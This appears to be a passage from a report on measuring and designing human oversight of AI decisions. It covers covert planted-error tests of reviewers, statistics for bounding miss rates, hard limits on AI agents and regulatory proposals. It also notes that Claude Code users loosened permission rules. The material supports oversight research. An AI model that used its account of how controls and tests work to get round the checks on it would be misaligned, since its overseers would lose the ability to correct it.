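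Referees decide some appeals without AI to keep their skills. The World Economic Forum article on the "oversight paradox" recommends that institutions require such practice, just as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. Referees also give a reason whether they agree with the AI or not, because extra paperwork for overrides alone can discourage referees from overriding. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, warn that reviewers who must file a report after each override may let a bad output stand if they doubt they could justify changing it.

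*Keeping an Eye on AI* offers a longer template for this kind of specification. The researchers tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they noticed that two people shared formal responsibility for oversight, so each might leave the work to the other. Filling in the template can expose that kind of flaw before anyone uses the system, but it can't show how many errors the reviewers will catch.

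### How airports test their screeners

Airport security screeners almost never see a real bomb, so their employers can't judge them by waiting for one. Many airports instead use threat image projection, a form of planted-error testing:

1. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun, knife or other prohibited item to the scans of between 1% and 4% of passengers' bags.
2. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button.
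3. The screener immediately learns whether the software planted the item.
4. If it did, the screener examines the scan again without the item. If it didn't, staff inspect the bag.
5. The software records whether the screener caught or missed each planted item.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of results from a European airport, covering 728 screeners and about 1.2 million planted images. Some images are much easier than others, so a poor screener can score well on a short run of easy ones. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as screeners caught less than 90% on average, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and 30% from chance.

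A reliability of 0.7 is good enough for a first impression. If a score can cost someone a job or send them for retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. They found that reliability rose with the number of images as a standard formula predicts:

**r₂ = k·r₁ / [1 + (k − 1)·r₁]**

Here *r₁* is the reliability of the original test, *k* is how many times longer the new test is, and *r₂* is the new test's reliability. If a 100-image test has a reliability of 0.7, a screener would need to see about 170 images to reach 0.8 and about 390 to reach 0.9. At this airport, where the software's target rate for planting items was 2.9% of scans, a screener would have to scan more than 13,000 bags to see 390 planted items.

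The scores also have to predict how well screeners find real items. The airport regularly sent people through security with prohibited items in their bags, and Buser and colleagues found that scores on planted images predicted which screeners would catch these items. Mitroff and colleagues had earlier found only a modest correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another, so an organisation that copies the method should check its own scores against real errors.

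Planting items may also improve detection. People are less likely to spot something that rarely appears, and planted images make prohibited items appear more often. An employer that stops the tests after a good result could therefore lose some of the performance it measured.

The airport's system counts hits and misses but not false alarms, so a screener who pressed the button for every bag would score 100%. A test of Nevada's referees should also include drafts that independent experts have confirmed as correct. The agency could then measure the detection rate and the false override rate, and it needs both to work out whether review reduces errors overall.

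### What 59 catches can show

Suppose a reviewer catches all 59 errors in a test. If they miss a share *m* of errors in the long run, and each planted error is an independent trial, their chance of catching all *n* errors is:

**(1 − m)ⁿ**

A reviewer who misses 5% of errors has a 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, chance of catching all 59 errors in the test. A worse reviewer has a smaller chance. A perfect score therefore lets the organisation reject a miss rate of 5% or more at 95% confidence. With 58 errors the chance is 5.1%, just above the 5% threshold.

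| Miss rate to reject | Planted errors the reviewer must catch without a miss |
|---|---|
| 20% or more | 14 |
| 10% or more | 29 |
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |

A perfect score doesn't show that the reviewer never misses anything. Even a reviewer who misses only 1% of errors has about a 45% chance of missing at least one of the 59 planted errors. After one miss in 59, the test can rule out only miss rates above about 7.8%. An organisation that wants to allow one miss and still rule out a miss rate of 5% needs to plant 93 errors.

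Collecting enough results can take a long time. If a referee reviews 20 drafts a day and 2% of them contain planted errors, it takes about seven months to test the referee on 59 errors. Planting more would speed up the test, but errors would then be more common than in ordinary work and probably easier to notice. The agency could also combine the results of several referees, though a good average can hide a referee who misses many errors.

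The errors need to vary as well. Fifty-nine drafts that each overlook a payslip would mainly show whether the referee notices missing payslips.

### Why the test has to be realistic and unannounced

Reviewers can learn to spot planted errors that look different from real ones. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners thought about a third of the planted images at one airport looked unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that artificial-looking images may make the method less effective. For example, a screener who would miss a real knife could spot a planted one by the unnatural edge around it.

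An agency could base its planted errors on mistakes the AI has already made. But it knows only about the mistakes that someone caught, which are probably the easier ones to spot. To find harder examples, it could have experts decide a random sample of old cases from scratch and compare their rulings with the AI's.

Reviewers can know that tests happen, as the airport's screeners did, but they shouldn't know when. Otherwise they may check more carefully than usual during the test. *Covert Testing*, a page from the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), describes tests in which local police get a warning that morning, for safety. Local TSA managers find out only once testing has started, so they can't put their best officers on duty beforehand. The testers discuss the results with managers and officers afterwards.

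A planted error must also never harm anyone. Nevada could plant the errors in copies of closed cases and have the software keep any ruling on those copies from leaving the agency, whatever the referee decides.

### What a reviewer needs

A poor test result shows that review isn't working, but the agency still has to find out why. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions:

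- **Causal power.** They can change the system or its effects enough to reduce the risk. A stop button that doesn't work gives them no such power.
- **Epistemic access.** They know enough to recognise the risk and choose a suitable response.
- **Self-control.** They can decide what to do and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that nobody could keep paying attention.
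- **Fitting intentions.** They want to reduce the risk. A hiring manager who also oversees fairness may not, if fixing an unfair result means interviewing people who seem less suitable.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions also make someone morally responsible for the result. They summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A reviewer who lacks the power or knowledge to prevent a failure is therefore a poor safeguard and should not be blamed for it.

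An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) fits this account. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those with one. But this finding is about how people felt, and doesn't show that giving overseers a choice prevents crashes.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to the overseer's job. It recommends giving overseers stimulating work and more autonomy, which could help them stay attentive and motivated. It also acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop someone with bad intentions or a conflict of interest.

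Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, because that depends on context. Their conditions can help explain why referees missed planted errors, but an agency can't use them to predict how many its referees will miss.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* shares two authors with the earlier paper and builds on its conditions, but defines effective oversight by its results, as oversight that makes harm less likely and less severe. It also breaks the conditions into more practical questions. Does the relevant information reach the overseers, and do they notice it and interpret it correctly? Can they act, and is there a workable action to take?

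The two papers also define oversight differently. Sterz and colleagues exclude monitoring a system's performance and making engineering decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* includes both in a "systemic" layer, where developers look for patterns across many outputs and may retrain or redesign the system. Its real-time layer covers individual outputs, and its compliance layer covers the enforcement of laws and contracts.

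The systemic layer could have helped in Allegheny County. Someone who looked at thousands of the child welfare tool's database queries together might have noticed the false zeros.

Defining effective oversight by its results makes it more like a control, but rare harms are hard to count. *Keeping an Eye on AI* acknowledges that standard methods may not be good enough to test whether oversight meets legal requirements. Planting errors can measure how well reviewers in the real-time layer detect them, but a reviewer's score doesn't show whether anyone is looking for faults across the whole system.

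### Who should require the evidence?

Green would make government agencies prove that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. He surveyed policies on human oversight and found none that required this. An agency would first have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision. He would ban some uses, including facial recognition by the police, because better accuracy or better reviewers wouldn't make those uses just.

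For other uses, he considers how much discretion the decision needs and whether the algorithm is trustworthy. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness on the task, and outsiders can examine its code and training data.

| | The decision needs little discretion | The decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **The algorithm isn't trustworthy** | People decide. The algorithm may help if rigorous research shows a benefit. | People decide without the algorithm. |
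| **The algorithm is trustworthy** | The algorithm makes all or most of the decision. | People decide. The algorithm may help if rigorous research shows a benefit. |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must show that they can oversee it and that using it improves decisions. Green suggests laboratory experiments with members of the public, followed by experiments with the staff who would do the job. The agency must also plan to keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm, for example by checking whether they override it more often for one racial group.

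The agency would then have to publish its case and get approval from the public or an elected body. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's permission before they use surveillance technology. The council discusses each department's report at a public meeting and can reject the proposal.

This would make it harder for senior officials to blame a reviewer for a system the officials chose. But if a supplier updates the model six months after approval, the experiments describe a system the agency no longer uses. Planted-error tests could help, because the agency can repeat them after each update.

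Crootof and colleagues want regulators to deal with the whole system and to specify which role the person in the loop has, or make companies specify it. A company that defends its choice well could face lighter scrutiny. If a company refuses to specify a role, it could face a fine, or a court could presume that it acted in bad faith.

One detailed example comes from US railway rules for systems that stop trains automatically. Designers must keep the operator "in the loop" for at least 30 minutes at a time, warn them before they need to act, and give them feedback on what the automation did and why. Displays may use no more than seven colours. Companies must also write down their assumptions about how people will perform, so that they can check them against experience later. An agency that uses AI could do the same by recording the share of errors it expects reviewers to catch.

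The rules for nuclear reactors are less specific, but detailed guidelines support them. Since the Three Mile Island accident, certain applicants have had to submit a control room design that reflects "state-of-the-art human factor principles". The regulator's guidelines run to 563 pages and cover displays, alarms and workstations. The rules for certain medical devices leave most of the design to the manufacturer but require it to test whether the intended users can operate the device effectively.

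Crootof and colleagues present these rules as successes, but don't compare accident rates before and after them. They also acknowledge that such expensive regulation may be harder to justify where failures don't threaten lives. The approach to medical devices may suit AI best, because a requirement to test with real users still makes sense after a supplier changes the software, while a rule about screen colours may not.

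A legislature could combine the two proposals. Green's process would determine whether an agency may use an algorithm at all, and rules like those for railways would govern how staff work with it afterwards.

### Reviewing only selected cases

Neither proposal gives reviewers more time. An organisation that can't check every output properly may do better to have people check fewer, provided it selects the right ones. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring tool that identifies applications the AI has obviously assessed fairly, so staff can concentrate on the others.

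In a method called conformal prediction, the system produces a set of possible answers instead of one. The set contains the correct answer with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. The system uses the answer if there is only one in the set, and a person chooses if there are several. In some tasks, limiting people to the answers in the set made the combined decisions of person and system more accurate.

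But the 95% is an average over all cases, so the cases with only one answer, which no person checks, could be wrong more than 5% of the time. The guarantee can also fail if new cases differ from the ones that engineers used to set up the system.

The organisation should therefore check a random sample of the outputs that nobody reviewed. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases, refers 1,500 to staff and decides the other 8,500 itself. If auditors thoroughly check 299 random cases from the 8,500 and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. That could still leave as many as 84 wrong decisions.

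### Limits that don't need an alert reviewer

Some controls keep working when nobody is paying attention. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its bills. It could set these limits:

- *Narrow permissions:* the agent can pay existing suppliers but can't add a supplier or change bank details.
- *Spending limits:* it can spend up to $500 on each payment and $2,000 a day.
- *Delays:* each payment leaves the account after 24 hours, and staff can cancel it before then.
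- *Reversible actions:* files that the agent deletes stay in a recovery folder for 30 days.

Even if nobody looks at the account for a week, the agent can lose at most $14,000. Engineers can test the limits by having the agent attempt thousands of forbidden payments, which is much easier than testing a person thousands of times.

But the software can't judge whether a permitted payment is right. It would allow four $500 payments for work that a supplier never did. A delay helps only if someone checks during it. Nothing can reliably undo the release of private information. Money is also a poor measure of some harms. A wrongly refused benefit of $300 would fall below the company's payment limit, but the claimant could lose their home as a result.

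People also have to choose the limits and deal with exceptions. If a limit blocks too much legitimate work, staff will want to loosen it. Many Claude Code users did this by writing rules that allowed almost any command.

Developers can apply similar limits to the release of AI systems. They can turn legal and safety requirements into automated checks that block the release of a new version if it fails a safety test. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of this and related methods. Many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic working conditions.

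Such limits may become more important as AI agents work together. *Keeping an Eye on AI* suggests that real-time human oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, which may need guardrails before deployment.

### The case for taking people out

The law professor Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, argues that the law should sometimes require automation and forbid human intervention. She thinks lawmakers apply a double standard by focusing on AI's failures without asking how often people fail at the same task. She would compare people and machines on six points:

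- how well they perform now
- how many people they can serve
- how well anyone can explain their decisions
- how easily anyone can trace their failures
- how much they are likely to improve
- who is liable when they cause harm

Lobel gives an example from aviation, where aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation in certain airspace if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on. She also discusses a 2023 California bill that would have required a human safety driver in self-driving trucks. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and Lobel agrees with the veto because she thinks a driver who can override the truck may make it less safe.

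The evidence on combining people with AI supports part of Lobel's argument, since people often make a stronger system worse. But the aviation rule covers one narrow, well-measured task, and pilots stay in the cockpit, on the loop for altitude rather than out of it. Lobel also cites a US government figure that human error causes 94% of serious crashes. That figure doesn't show how many of those crashes a self-driving vehicle would avoid, or how many new ones it would cause.

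Lobel wants lawmakers to consider safety separately from job losses. Crootof and colleagues make a similar point about people who defend their jobs by claiming to catch errors. If the real purpose of requiring a human is to protect truck drivers' jobs, lawmakers should say so, and voters can decide whether that is worth any additional accidents.

The strongest reply to Lobel is that there may be good reasons to keep a human decision-maker even when an algorithm is more accurate. Crootof and colleagues argue that a court might reasonably keep a human judge even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better, because a defendant has a claim to a judge's attention and reasons. Dignity gives no such reason to have a person approve each interception of an incoming missile, because the target is not a person. Lobel reports experiments in which patients gave up better healthcare to have a human decide.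 She regards this as irrational, but it may be a sensible choice for a patient who wants someone to listen to them.

An organisation should state how many more errors that trade would cause. Suppose an algorithm alone would get 4% of 10,000 decisions wrong, and a judge using it would get 5% wrong. Keeping the judge would mean 100 more wrong decisions. Some people would accept that in exchange for a hearing before a human being, but few would if the judge signed the decision without reading the file.

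The argument from accountability has a similar limit. An official can answer for a decision in a way that a machine can't, even if a company can pay compensation for the machine's mistake. But an official who approves a decision every two seconds can't say much to justify each one either.

People don't have to take part in every decision to provide dignity and accountability. Lobel gives the example of clearing old criminal records automatically, so that people who qualify don't have to apply. A law could stop officials from delaying these clearances and still let anyone the system overlooked ask an official to examine their case.
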